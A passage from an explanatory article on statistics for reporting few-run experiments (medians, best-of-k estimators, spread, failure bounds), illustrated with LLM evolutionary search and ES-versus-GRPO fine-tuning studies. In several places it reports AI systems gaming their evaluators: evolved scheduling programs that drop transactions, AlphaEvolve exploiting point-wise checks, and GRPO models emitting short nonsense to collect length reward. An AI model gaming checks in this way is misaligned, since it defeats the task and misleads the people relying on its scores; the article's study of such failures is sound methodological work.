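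However, the same range is not a reliable interval for the mean. The forum post *what can you do with barely any data* explains that the guarantee carries over to the mean if the distribution is symmetric. Method A's distribution is not symmetric, and its range misses the true mean of 80 whenever all five runs succeed, which happens 33% of the time. The post also warns that the minimum and maximum are extremely sensitive to outliers. One extreme run can make the interval too wide to be useful, but the probability that the interval contains the median stays the same.

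### Standard deviation and standard error

Many papers report a result such as "70 ± 8" without explaining the second number. It could be the SD of single runs or the standard error, s/√n, which estimates how far the sample mean typically is from the true mean. For the five example scores, 70 ± 8 (the SD), 70 ± 3.6 (the standard error) and 70 ± 9.9 (the 95% confidence interval) are all correct. A reader who mistakes the standard error for the confidence interval will think the mean is almost three times as precise as it is.

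Quadrupling the number of runs roughly halves the standard error, while the SD only settles closer to its true value.

The opposite mistake is to read "mean ± SD" as a confidence interval for the mean. How wrong this is depends on the number of runs. The table shows how often each range would contain the true mean if the runs' results were normally distributed.

| Runs | Mean ± standard error | Mean ± SD | Range needed for 95% |
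| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 58% | 77% | ± 2.48 SD |
| 5 | 63% | 91% | ± 1.24 SD |
| 10 | 66% | 99% | ± 0.72 SD |

With three runs, "mean ± SD" is too narrow for a 95% confidence interval, and with ten it is wider than necessary. It can also mislead readers about single runs. About two-thirds of normally distributed runs fall within one SD of the mean, so method A's true mean and SD of 80 ± 40 suggest typical scores between 40 and 120, but every run scores either 0 or 100. A paper should state which quantity follows the ± sign and how many runs it is based on, so that readers can convert between an SD and a confidence interval.

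### Should quantiles replace means?

Researchers in evolutionary computation have argued about this for more than twenty years. Ivković, Jakobović and Golub (2016) propose quantiles as the standard measure in *Measuring performance of optimization algorithms in evolutionary computation*. A quantile is a score that a given share of runs reaches or beats, and the median is the quantile for 50%. Earlier critics of the mean proposed reporting the best solution found, but others replied that nobody can reliably reproduce a best result.

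Ivković and colleagues mainly argue that a mean predicts the sum of many results, which users seldom care about. Someone who runs a search once wants to know what result to expect, and someone who runs it several times wants to know how good the best result will be. Quantiles help with both. If lower results are better and half of all runs reach 1,000 or less, one run has a 50% chance of doing so, and the probability that at least one of four runs will do so is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%.

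They also object to adding a symmetric measure of spread such as the SD, because it doesn't distinguish variation towards better results, which is welcome in a search for good solutions, from variation towards worse ones. They recommend reporting a second quantile instead.

The argument for the median is strongest when researchers measure the time a search takes to reach a target. If some runs never reach it, the mean time is infinite or undefined, but the median still exists as long as more than half of the runs succeed. *Probability and Certainty in the Performance of Evolutionary and Swarm Optimization Algorithms* (2022), a follow-up study, shows how misleading the mean can be if researchers leave out the failed runs. It ran seven algorithms 101 times on each of 20 problems and stopped any run that had not reached the target after 100,000 evaluations. On one problem, an algorithm that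 wandered at random succeeded in only one run, on the first evaluation. Its mean over successful runs was therefore one evaluation, the best of all seven algorithms.

The follow-up also compared solution quality after 10,000 evaluations. JDE had the best average rank across the problems when algorithms were ranked by mean, and JADE had the best when they were ranked by median. Both are evolutionary algorithms of the same family. The mean and median disagreed about this pair on six problems. According to the study, the full set of runs supported the median on five of these and showed a near tie on the sixth. On one of the five, 82 of JADE's 101 runs were better than JDE's best run, but JDE had the better mean because a few JADE runs ended very badly.

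This is good evidence that the median describes an ordinary run better, but weaker evidence that it is the better measure overall. The study sorted each algorithm's runs from best to worst, compared the runs at each place in the list, and mostly judged algorithms by how many places they won. That method counts how often an algorithm is ahead but gives little weight to how far behind it falls when it fails, which affects the mean much more than the median.

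The mean matters when costs add up. The follow-up gives the example of a company that pays its owner 1,990 and eight employees between 300 and 350 each. The median of 330 is more informative for a job applicant, but multiplying the mean of 510 by nine gives the total wage bill. Similarly, a delivery firm that runs a route-planning search every morning pays for the full length of each route, including the bad ones.

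There is also a way to compute a mean time when some runs fail. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in *COCO*, a guide to a platform for benchmarking optimisation methods, add up the evaluations used in all runs, successful or not, and divide by the number of successes. Suppose eight of ten runs reach the target after 1,000 evaluations each and two give up after 5,000. The result is

(8 × 1,000 + 2 × 5,000) / 8 = 2,250

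evaluations, which estimates the average cost of restarting the search until it succeeds. The median is 1,000, less than half of what a regular user would pay on average. *Benchmarking in Optimization* calls this measure the "gold standard" for optimising continuous variables. It also describes an alternative based on quantiles, in which each failed run counts as, for example, ten times the maximum allowed time, and researchers then usually take the median.

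The average number of evaluations depends on when failed runs stop. If the two failures had stopped after 2,000 evaluations, the average would be 1,500. Hansen and colleagues consider such averages meaningful only if the distribution has no heavy tail.

With three to five runs, the arguments for using quantiles mostly support only the median. *Benchmarking in Optimization* warns that quantiles are probably meaningless for small data sets, and Ivković and colleagues agree that quantiles far from the median need larger samples. When the runs clearly divide into successes and failures, reporting the two groups separately is more informative. "Four of five runs succeeded, with a score of 100" lets a reader work out both the mean and the median, and shows that the failure rate is based on one failure. Such rates remain uncertain even in larger samples. Hansen and colleagues note that 4 successes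 in 15 runs are not significantly different from none in 15 at the usual 5% level.

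## What does the best run show?

A method's best score tends to improve with more runs, even if the method stays the same. If scores are normally distributed, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations (SD) above the true mean, and the best of forty is 2.16 SD above it. A best score therefore means little unless the reader knows how many runs it came from.

### How the best score grows

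The last column of this table applies the expected values for normal data to a method with a true mean of 70 and an SD of 8.

| Runs | Expected best, in SDs above the mean | Expected best score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 70.0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 76.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 79.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 82.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 84.9 |
| 40 | 2.16 | 87.3 |

If one laboratory runs this method ten times and another runs it three times, the first will on average report a best score 5.5 points higher. The first laboratory has a 10/13, or 77%, chance of getting the best of the 13 runs. This chance is the same for any distribution of scores without ties, because each run is equally likely to be the best. For the same reason, a reader who runs the method once has a one in eleven chance of beating a reported best-of-ten score.

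A best-of-ten score can't be converted into a best-of-three score in any general way, because how much the expected best rises with more runs depends on the shape of the distribution. For an exponential distribution, which has a long tail of high scores, the expected best of three runs is 0.83 SDs above the mean, almost the same as for normal data, but the expected best of forty is 3.28 SDs above it. When scores have a ceiling, the best score stops rising once a run reaches it. Method A from the previous section scores 100 in 80% of its runs and 0 in the rest, so its best of three is already 100 in 99% of studies.

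The number of runs can also change which method looks better. Suppose a steady method has a mean of 70 and an SD of 4, an erratic one has a mean of 66 and an SD of 8, and both are normally distributed. The steady method has the higher expected best for up to three runs (73.4 against 72.8 at three runs), but the erratic one leads from four runs onwards, and by ten runs it leads by 78.3 to 76.2. These are expected values, so sampling error does not explain the reversal. Someone who can do ten runs and keep the best result should choose the erratic method.

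### Checkpoints and settings are also tries

A study that reports the highest score from any checkpoint is reporting a maximum, even if it doesn't mention a best run. Suppose a model stops improving halfway through training, and researchers test twenty checkpoints after that point. If each test has an independent error with an SD of 2 points, the highest of the twenty scores will on average be 3.7 points above the model's true level. The inflation is smaller if every checkpoint answers the same questions, because an unusually easy set raises all twenty scores together without widening the gap between the peak and the average. But as long as some independent error remains, a method tested every 10 steps will tend to show a higher peak than the same method tested every 100 steps. The maximum-based scoring of Atari games, mentioned in the first section, has this problem.

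Tuning can inflate the best result in a similar way. Researchers might try twenty learning rates, train one model with each, and report the best. If all twenty work equally well and single runs have an SD of 2 points, the winner will again look 3.7 points better than it is, on average. Training three models per learning rate and comparing the means reduces this to 2.2 points. If the rival method is tried with only two settings, its best single run is inflated by 1.1 points, so the more heavily tuned method looks 2.6 points better even if the two are equally good.

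In practice, tuning usually finds some real improvement as well, but the winning score does not show how much of the gain is real. That can be estimated by training the chosen setting again with new seeds, because the new runs had no influence on the choice.

These choices multiply, so ten settings, five runs of each and twenty checkpoints per run produce a thousand scores. A paper might report the highest of these and describe its sample as five runs.

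### Should studies report the best result at all?

Researchers in evolutionary computation have disagreed about this since at least 2002, when Eiben and Jelasity argued that average performance is often not very relevant in practice. *Probability and Certainty in the Performance of Evolutionary and Swarm Optimization Algorithms* quotes their point that users often want the best solution found in a certain number of runs or days. For example, an engineer searching for an antenna design will build only one antenna and can discard the other designs without loss.

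Birattari and Dorigo (2007), in *How to assess and report the performance of a stochastic algorithm*, try to refute the main argument for reporting the best result instead of a central statistic. According to Ivković and colleagues, Birattari and Dorigo object that other researchers cannot reproduce a best result, and recommend the mean. They still accept that it is legitimate to run an algorithm N times and use the best result, and that a proper research method should take this practice into account.

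The objection about reproducibility is strongest when nobody knows how many runs produced the result. If the number is fixed and published, another laboratory can do the same number of runs and compare, though both its best score and its mean will differ from the originals. For ten normally distributed runs, the SD of the best score is 0.59 times that of a single run, and the SD of the mean is 0.32 times. The best score therefore varies almost twice as much as the mean, which makes it harder to reproduce but not impossible. The difference can be far larger when the scores have a heavy upper tail.

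One way to reconcile the two positions is to treat the restarts as part of the algorithm. "Run the search ten times and keep the best result" is itself an algorithm, and using it once takes as much computation as ten ordinary runs. Its average performance is the expected best-of-ten score, so a researcher can report a mean, as Birattari and Dorigo want, of the quantity that Eiben and Jelasity care about. A single best-of-ten score is only one observation of this larger algorithm, just as one training run is only one observation of a training method.

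Counting restarts as part of the algorithm also makes it easier to compare computing time fairly. Ten restarts should be compared with other uses of the same computing time, such as one run ten times as long. Another option, known as bet-and-run, is to start several short runs and continue only the most promising one.

Ivković and colleagues would allow best results in a statistical test if the researchers fix the number of attempts in advance and the advantage recurs over many experiments. For a single problem, they prefer quantiles. The follow-up study measured peak performance as the score that the best 10% of runs reach. A user has a 27% chance of reaching this score at least once in three runs, 65% in ten and 99% in forty. A study with three runs can hardly estimate this score, since 73% of the time none of its runs will be in the top tenth.

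### Estimating the best of k from n runs

A researcher who has logged n runs can estimate how good the best of k runs would be without launching new ones, as long as k is no larger than n. To do this, the researcher takes the best score from every possible group of k logged runs and averages those scores.

This is quick to calculate without listing the groups. Sort the scores from worst to best and call them x₍₁₎, x₍₂₎ and so on up to x₍ₙ₎. Let C(n, k) be the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The score x₍ᵢ₎ is the best in a group if the group contains it and draws its other k − 1 members from the i − 1 runs below it, which can happen in C(i − 1, k − 1) ways. The estimate is therefore

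expected best of k = Σ x₍ᵢ₎ × C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k)

where the sum runs from i = k to i = n. When lower scores are better, sorting from worst to best means starting with the highest.

Take the five example scores from the first section, 60, 66, 68, 76 and 80, and suppose we want the expected best of three. There are C(5, 3) = 10 possible groups. The 80 is best in six of them, the 76 in three, and the 68 in one, which gives

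(6 × 80 + 3 × 76 + 1 × 68) / 10 = 77.6

The same five runs give an estimate for every k up to five:

| k | Expected best of k | Weight of the top score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70.0 | 20% |
| 2 | 75.0 | 40% |
| 3 | 77.6 | 60% |
| 4 | 79.2 | 80% |
| 5 | 80.0 | 100% |

For k = 1 the formula gives the ordinary mean. If the runs are independent, the estimate is correct on average for every k in the table, whatever the shape of the distribution.

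The estimate can be imprecise when k is close to n, because the top score has a weight of k/n and the result depends heavily on that one run. At k = n, the estimate is the highest score observed. Ten runs are enough to estimate the best of three reasonably well, since the top run has a weight of 30%, but they provide only a single observation of the best of ten.

Each group must contain k different runs. If the runs are drawn with replacement, as in the usual bootstrap, the same run can appear twice and the estimate is too low. In this example, the estimate for the best of five would be 78.0 instead of 80, because about a third of the resampled groups would leave out the top run.

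A version of the formula for successes and failures may be more familiar to readers of papers on language models, where it goes by the name pass@k. If c of the n runs succeeded, the chance of at least one success among k of them is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) asked a language model for a program 2,000 times, independently, and treated the results as a pool from which to draw k attempts. This let them estimate how likely the best of k attempts was to match ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate LLM evolutionary search, at any given cost. With $20 per problem, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems. A variant that showed the model some earlier working programs did so on six.

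Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, because running all three methods cost more than $70 each time. Their calculation therefore treats ShinkaEvolve's score as a fixed target, although a second run might have scored higher or lower. The results are good evidence that simple sampling is competitive, but weak evidence about which method is better on any one problem.

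### Forty runs of LLM evolutionary search

Oved and colleagues used an estimator of this kind to test whether running a search once, as is usual, identifies the best method. They compared three strategies for LLM evolutionary search. OpenEvolve keeps separate populations of programs and an archive, EvoX also evolves its rule for selecting programs, and AdaEvolve is an adaptive variant. All three used the same language model, gpt-5-mini, and the same evaluators.

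The five tasks were scheduling work on servers that run language models (PRISM), planning data broadcasts with low transfer costs (Cloudcast), ordering transactions so that they finish quickly, and two geometry problems. Oved and colleagues ran each strategy 40 times on each task, for 200 iterations per run, and recorded the best score so far after every iteration. From these logs they could calculate the expected best score for any number of runs up to 40 and any run length up to 200 iterations.

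On Cloudcast, where higher scores are better, all three strategies changed places between one run and forty. The scores below are multiplied by 1,000.

| Strategy | Expected score of one run | Best of 40 runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EvoX | 1.19 (last) | 1.82 (first) |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 (second) | 1.52 (last) |
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 (first) | 1.59 (second) |

EvoX resembles the erratic method in the earlier example. Its best run is 0.63 above its average, while AdaEvolve's is 0.09 above. Someone who can run only one search would do better with AdaEvolve, and a study with one run per strategy would usually not show that EvoX could produce the best program of all.

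On the Heilbronn problem of placing points in a triangle, AdaEvolve also leads with one run and EvoX with forty, but the gap at forty runs is less than 1%. On PRISM, EvoX gains almost nothing from extra runs (26.254 with one and 26.256 with forty), while AdaEvolve rises from 26.285 to 26.788. The benefit of extra runs therefore depends on the task as well as the strategy.

The figures for forty runs are seriously limited because k equals n, so each is the score of one program that one search happened to find. Suppose each run has a one in forty chance of finding a program as good as EvoX's best on Cloudcast. If Oved and colleagues repeated the experiment, there would be a 36% chance that none of the forty new runs found one. An estimate for ten runs would be much steadier, because the top run would get only a quarter of the weight.

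Oved and colleagues also resampled their runs 2,000 times to see how often a smaller budget gives a different ranking from the full budget. This disagreement has to fall to zero at the full budget, because there the ranking is compared with itself. The analysis can therefore show that small budgets are unreliable, but not that forty runs are enough. In an appendix, they repeated the budget curves after removing each strategy's best run, or its best two on transaction scheduling, because a few lucky runs can determine the top of a curve. They advise readers to use this version only for trends.

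The logs also show how best to divide a fixed budget between more runs and longer runs. With about 800 proposed programs on PRISM, a tenth of the full budget, the best division was 4 runs of 196 iterations for EvoX and 36 runs of 22 iterations for OpenEvolve. With the full budget of 8,000, EvoX reached its best expected score on this task with 32 runs of 60 iterations, so using the remaining three-quarters of the budget to make the runs longer did not improve the score.

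These exact numbers are somewhat uncertain because they are also maxima. Each is the highest point on a grid of thousands of combinations, all calculated from the same forty runs. A new set of runs would probably put the highest point somewhere else, but the contrast between 4 long runs and 36 short ones is large enough that it may well appear again. Oved and colleagues say that predicting the best division without first exploring the grid is still an open problem.

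### The best score may come from a faulty evaluator

On transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve's best program scored 21,277, more than four times the score of the best program from either of the other strategies. The program scheduled only one of the 100 transactions in each workload. The evaluator accepted this because it checked the submitted list only for ordering and repetition errors, not for missing transactions.

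Two of AdaEvolve's forty runs exploited this gap. The formula for successes and failures gives the chance that a smaller study would have included at least one of them. For three runs it is

1 − C(38, 3) / C(40, 3) = 1 − 8,436 / 9,880 ≈ 15%

For ten runs it is 44%. A study with three runs would therefore probably have reported a legitimate score for AdaEvolve and missed the fault in the evaluator.

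OpenEvolve's best program, which scored 4,973, also left out about 45 of the 300 transactions in its three workloads. EvoX's best program, which scored 4,386, was the only one of the three to schedule all 300. Even so, EvoX comes last in the official ranking for forty runs, behind AdaEvolve in first place and OpenEvolve in second.

The exploits also affect the figures for one run, which are averages over all forty runs. AdaEvolve's average is 4,766, ahead of EvoX at 4,255 and OpenEvolve at 4,229. If both exploiting runs scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged only about 3,900, and AdaEvolve would rank last instead of first without them. Oved and colleagues disclose that they kept the exploits in their results to stay comparable with earlier work. But the transaction-scheduling results should not count as evidence that AdaEvolve is good at scheduling, whether one run is considered or many.

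This problem gets worse as the number of runs grows. A search favors whatever raises the score, so if a loophole scores higher than any legitimate solution, a single run that finds it will set the maximum. A mean over forty runs dilutes the error, and the median in this case would hardly have moved. Anyone reporting a best score should first inspect the program that achieved it.

### Choosing a winner from noisy scores

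The evaluators for PRISM and Cloudcast give the same program the same score every time, so an excellent plan is still excellent even if the search found it by luck. With noisy scoring, part of the winner's lead comes from luck in the test itself and disappears when someone tests the winner again.

Gideoni and colleagues demonstrate this with agent scaffolds, which are programs that organise several calls to a language model to answer one question. A scaffold might prompt the model for a solution, then a critique, then a revision. They compared three methods of searching for scaffolds that would help a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, solve problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Two were established systems, ADAS and ShinkaEvolve, and the third sampled 50 scaffolds independently.

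Each candidate answered the 30 questions of the 2024 competition three times, for 90 answers in total. The scaffold with the highest accuracy was then tested on the 2025 competition. All the winning scaffolds had more than 10% lower accuracy there. This doesn't prove that selection caused the drop, because the 2025 questions may have been harder. Two hand-designed scaffolds, which ask the model the same question five or ten times and take the most common answer, also did worse in 2025, but only by about 5%.

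Retesting the selected scaffolds on the same 2024 questions gives better evidence, because harder questions cannot explain a drop in accuracy. When Gideoni and colleagues evaluated the scaffolds ten times instead of three, their accuracies were lower than those that had led to their selection. Independent sampling had seemed the best of the three search methods after three evaluations, but after ten there was no clear difference between it and ShinkaEvolve. The estimated probability that ShinkaEvolve's scaffold would beat independent sampling's in a single evaluation was 0.49.

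Gideoni and colleagues calculate that reducing the SD of a scaffold's accuracy to half a point takes more than 60 evaluations of each question. This implies an SD of about 2.2 points after three evaluations. With that SD, the highest-scoring of 50 equally good scaffolds would appear about 5 points better than it was.

Now suppose instead that the scaffolds differ in true quality, also with an SD of 2.2 points, and that both quality and test error are normally distributed. Write τ for the SD of true quality and σ for that of the test error, as in the first section. On average, the share of the winner's lead that is real is

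τ² / (τ² + σ²)

which is half when the two are equal. The next table shows the result of choosing the best of 50 scaffolds, with all leads measured in points above the average scaffold.

| Evaluations per scaffold | Apparent lead of the winner | True lead of the winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 7.1 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 5.7 | 4.4 |

More careful testing picks a better winner but gives it a worse score. A researcher who compared the two procedures by their winning scores would therefore prefer the less careful one.

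Evaluating every scaffold ten times would be expensive, since a single evaluation usually costs between $1 and $10. Gideoni and colleagues recommend a cascade, in which every candidate gets a cheap test and only the most promising get a longer one. They estimate that giving the longer test to only the top fifth costs about half as much as giving it to every candidate. They also choose among the remaining scaffolds by the probability that one evaluation of a scaffold would beat one evaluation of each of the others, so that an occasional extreme score can't decide the choice.

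With these changes, independent sampling found a better scaffold than any that the searches had chosen without them, and this time the scaffold's performance held up on the 2025 questions. It did about as well as asking the model ten times and taking the most common answer, which requires no search. The earlier searches that had seemed successful had mostly picked scaffolds that scored well by chance.

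The second stage of a cascade also selects among candidates, so the finalists' scores from that stage are slightly inflated too. A fair estimate of the winner's performance requires evaluating it again after the final choice. Gideoni and colleagues recommend using at least 300 answers for this evaluation, or ten repetitions of a 30-question test, and reporting a 95% confidence interval.

### When only the best result matters

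In some projects, only the best run matters. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's LLM evolutionary search, on 67 mathematical problems. Many of these ask for an object, such as a function or an arrangement of points, that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible. A better object permanently improves the known bound, however many searches failed before one found it.

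Georgiev and colleagues studied repeated runs on one of these problems, an autocorrelation inequality. It asks for the largest constant C such that, for every non-negative function f on a certain interval, the peak of the convolution of f with itself is at least C times the square of the area under f. Any specific function gives an upper limit for C. Before AlphaEvolve, mathematicians knew that C lay between 1.28 and 1.50992, and AlphaEvolve found a function that lowered the upper limit to 1.5053. Another laboratory might need more runs to find such a function, but anyone can check this one immediately, so the result doesn't have the reproducibility problem that Birattari and Dorigo raised.

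A team that wants the best result also needs to know how to reach it cheaply. Georgiev and colleagues varied the number of processor threads working in parallel within each run. They averaged over 100 runs with 2 threads, 40 with 5, 20 with 10 and 10 with 20, so that every setting used 200 threads in total. Runs with 20 threads beat the previous bound much sooner than runs with 2, but made more calls to the language model before they did so. A team should therefore use many threads per run if it needs the result quickly, and few if it has little money and can wait.

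They also compared 50 runs that used a cheap language model with 20 runs that used an expensive one. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls to reach comparable results, but it cost about 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token. If the calls were of similar length, the cheap model's total cost was between a seventh and a fifteenth of the expensive one's. Running the cheap model many times was the cheapest way to beat the published bound, with language-model costs totaling a few dollars. A comparison of average quality per call would have clearly favored the expensive model.

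More runs did not always make up for a weaker model. On a harder problem, about geometric objects called Nikodym sets, the cheap model could not find the most elaborate constructions. Taking the best of many runs helps only if a single run has some chance of producing the desired result. If that chance is 1%, the probability of at least one success in 300 runs is 95%.

A reliable check is essential here too. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit faults in their evaluators. For example, a function had to be positive everywhere, but the evaluator tested it only at certain points. An invalid function that passes such a test can easily outscore every valid one. In mathematics, at least, researchers can often replace the quick test with an exact proof once the search has finished.

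Ivković and colleagues recommend reporting a record found in this way because it is mainly information about the problem. It is much weaker evidence about whether the search method is better than its rivals. Gideoni and colleagues left AlphaEvolve's results out of their ranking because its budget was unknown and probably much higher than their own $20 per problem. On the autocorrelation inequality, where lower is better, their bounds were 1.522 for ShinkaEvolve, 1.535 for independent sampling and 1.519 for the variant that showed the model earlier programs. AlphaEvolve's 1.5053 is clearly the best of the four, but without knowing how many attempts it took, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from a better method rather than a longer search.

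## What do the worst run and the spread show about reliability?

A team searching for a mathematical record can discard its failed runs, but a company that can afford to train only one model has to use the result, so it needs to know how often the method goes wrong and how badly. Studies usually address this by reporting the worst of a few runs or the SD, and both show less about the next run than readers tend to assume.

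### How often will the next run be worse?

Suppose a method has had n runs and someone starts another under the same conditions. There are now n + 1 runs and, ignoring ties, each is equally likely to be the worst. The new run is therefore worse than all the earlier ones with probability

1 / (n + 1)

which is 25% after three runs and 17% after five. It is just as likely to beat all the earlier ones, so it lands between the old worst and the old best with probability

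1 − 2 / (n + 1) = (n − 1) / (n + 1)

For any run distribution, the range of three runs covers half of all future runs on average, and the range of five covers two-thirds. The range of five runs contains the true median with 94% confidence, but containing one central value is much easier than containing most single runs. Coverage also varies a lot by chance, and in one study out of twenty, the range of five runs covers only about a third of future runs or less.

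Someone who plans several more runs can expect at least one to be worse than any in the study. If a study did n runs and a user does m, the chance that at least one of the user's runs is worse than all of the study's is m / (n + m). With five runs in the study and ten by the user, the chance is 67%.

These probabilities don't show how much worse the new run would be. In the BoolQ results after chemistry training, a fourth ES run would have a 25% chance of exceeding 0.127, the highest KL divergence of the first three, but those three runs don't rule out a jump to 4, like the one GRPO made.

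Worst scores get worse as runs are added, just as best scores improve. In the normally distributed example with a mean of 70 and an SD of 8, the expected worst score is 63.2 in three runs and 57.7 in ten.

### When every run succeeds

Many papers report that no run failed. If a method fails in a share p of its runs, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

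p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of three runs fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 63%, because a method that fails in 63% of its runs would still produce three clean runs one time in twenty. This bound is not an estimate of the failure rate. A method that fails 1% of the time would produce three clean runs 97% of the time, so three clean runs are not enough to distinguish between these two methods.

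| Runs | Chance that the next run is the worst yet | Average share of runs inside the range | Upper bound on the failure rate if none failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 25% | 50% | 63% |
| 4 | 20% | 60% | 53% |
| 5 | 17% | 67% | 45% |
| 10 | 9% | 82% | 26% |
| 59 | 2% | 97% | 5% |

It takes 59 clean runs to bound the failure rate at 5%, which few groups could afford with a large language model.

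Researchers need to define failure before they see the scores. Otherwise they can set the threshold just below their worst run and report no failures. Even without a threshold set in advance, the same formula bounds the share of future runs that would be worse than the worst one observed. With three runs, that share could be as high as 63%.

None of the three ES runs made a large jump on BoolQ, but three runs without one are compatible with any jump rate up to 63%, so ES could easily jump as often as GRPO.

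### Is ES steadier than GRPO?

The best-known claim about reliability in this area comes from Qiu and colleagues, who concluded in September 2025 that ES gives more consistent results than GRPO. Their February 2026 revision repeats the claim with the same numbers. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to give short answers, with a reward that depended only on the difference in length between an answer and the shortest correct answer. On the rescaled reward, 1 means the lengths match and 0 means they differ by 2,000 characters.

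Each setting had four runs of 1,000 iterations. For ES, the setting was the size of the random noise, and for GRPO, it was the strength of a penalty on KL divergence from the original model.

| Setting | Reward, mean ± SD | KL divergence, mean ± SD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ES, noise 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 |
| ES, noise 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 |
| GRPO, no penalty* | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 |
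| GRPO, penalty 0.01* | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 |
| GRPO, penalty 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 |
| GRPO, penalty 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 |

Asterisks mark settings in which some models exploited the reward, and the figures exclude those models. The standard deviations for reward, in characters, are 8 and 16 for ES and between 76 and 124 for GRPO.

Qiu and colleagues write that GRPO's SD is 15.5 times higher. They do not name the settings behind this figure, but it matches the largest GRPO SD divided by the smallest ES SD, 0.062/0.004. Of the eight ways to pair a GRPO setting with an ES setting, this one gives the highest ratio; the lowest is 4.75, from 0.038/0.008. An SD printed as 0.004 could also be anything from 0.0035 to 0.0045 before rounding, which by itself allows ratios from about 14 to 18.

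Four runs give only a rough idea of an SD. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true SD runs from 0.57 to 3.7 times the observed one. The usual test for comparing two SDs divides the larger variance by the smaller. When two methods have the same true SD and four runs each, this ratio exceeds 15.4 in 5% of studies. One SD must therefore be more than √15.4, or about 3.9, times the other for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The factor is 6.2 for three runs of each method, 3.1 for five and 2.0 for ten.

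All eight pairings for reward pass this test. For KL divergence, GRPO with a penalty of 0.0167 has an SD of 0.811, and ES with the larger noise has an SD of 0.212. Their ratio of 3.83 narrowly fails, with a p-value of 5.4%. The reward ratio for the same two settings, the 4.75 above, passes with a p-value of 2.9%. These results are too close to support different conclusions about reward and KL divergence.

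Averaging the variances within each method gives a fairer single figure. If we include only the two GRPO settings without asterisks, the SDs for reward are about 0.051 for GRPO and 0.006 for ES, a ratio of about 8. The 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from about 3 to 20, so the data support a real difference in spread on this task but leave its size uncertain.

The interval depends heavily on the assumption that scores are normally distributed. Method A from the earlier example scores 100 in 80% of its runs and 0 in the rest. If two laboratories each ran A four times, there is a 48% chance that exactly one of them would get identical scores, and so an SD of zero. The test would then show a significant difference in spread even though both laboratories ran the same method. GRPO's KL divergences also seem skewed, since they cannot be negative and a mean of 1.384 with an SD of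 1.187 is hard to reconcile with a normal distribution.

The task was very narrow. Training used two prompts, one asking for 3 + 5 and the other asking whether penguins can fly, and the test used eight prompts with 20 answers each. In their ICML slides, Qiu and colleagues show the lower variance as a result on this task, then list "stability across runs" among the general advantages of ES. They report accuracies on Countdown for seven models, but without any measure of spread.

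### Runs that exploited the reward

GRPO with a weak penalty or none sometimes learned reward hacking, answering with a few nonsensical symbols that earn a high reward because they are short. Qiu and colleagues excluded such models from the table. This makes sense for judging how good the usable models are, but not for judging reliability, because it removes the failures that a user would worry about. Excluding method A's failures would likewise reduce its SD to zero, although one run in five fails.

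The exclusion probably makes GRPO look more reliable. A model that writes symbols instead of words has moved a long way from the original, so including it would most likely have raised GRPO's SD for KL divergence. The effect on the reward SD is harder to guess, because hacked answers score well.

The table does not list how many runs were left out. An SD needs at least two runs, so each setting with an asterisk presumably had one or two of its four runs left out, which would mean two to four hacked runs out of eight. ES had no hacked runs in 12, four at each of three noise levels. If its hacking rate is the same at all three levels, the upper bound on that rate is 22%.

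The strength of this evidence depends heavily on the number of hacked runs, which an extra column in the table could have reported. If hacking were unrelated to the method and occurred at random among these 20 runs, two hacked runs would both fall among the eight GRPO runs 15% of the time, which is unremarkable. Four hacked runs would all be GRPO runs only 1.4% of the time.

A second filter affects the spread less visibly. Qiu and colleagues tried 11 penalty strengths for GRPO and kept settings with a mean reward above 0.85. One terrible run would probably pull a setting's mean below that cut-off, so the table would omit its large SD. Luck may have decided whether some settings were kept. The table includes penalties of 0.0167 and 0.0464 but not 0.0278, which lies between them.

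### Accuracy after four tasks

Hoy and colleagues ran a broader test, training each method three times on four tasks in sequence. The accuracies below, in percent, are from the end of the sequence.

| Task | ES, mean ± SD | GRPO, mean ± SD | Worst ES run | Worst GRPO run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countdown | 64.9 ± 8.8 | 70.5 ± 3.8 | 54.7 to 59.8 | 66.1 to 68.3 |
| Mathematics | 69.9 ± 1.0 | 74.3 ± 5.8 | 68.8 to 69.3 | 67.6 to 70.9 |
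| Chemistry | 73.8 ± 1.6 | 66.1 ± 7.1 | 72.0 to 72.9 | 57.9 to 62.0 |
| BoolQ | 87.5 ± 0.6 | 89.8 ± 1.3 | 86.8 to 87.2 | 88.3 to 89.0 |

Hoy and colleagues do not report the worst accuracies, but the worst of three runs must be between 0.58 and 1.15 SDs below the mean. It is 0.58 SDs below if it ties with the middle run, and 1.15 SDs below if the other two runs tie.

Neither method is steadier on every task. The SD is larger for ES on Countdown (8.78 against 3.77) and for GRPO on chemistry (7.05 against 1.59). GRPO's worst chemistry run was more serious than ES's worst Countdown run, because it scored below the untrained model, which gets about 63%. On Countdown the untrained model gets only about 20%, and even the worst ES run still showed most of the gain from training.

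A method with a larger spread can still have the better worst run. On BoolQ, GRPO's SD is twice that of ES, yet its worst run beat the best ES run, which can't have exceeded 88.2%. On mathematics, GRPO's SD is almost six times that of ES, and its worst run may still have been better. Anyone choosing a method for reliability should compare the low scores directly, because the SD also includes variation among good results.

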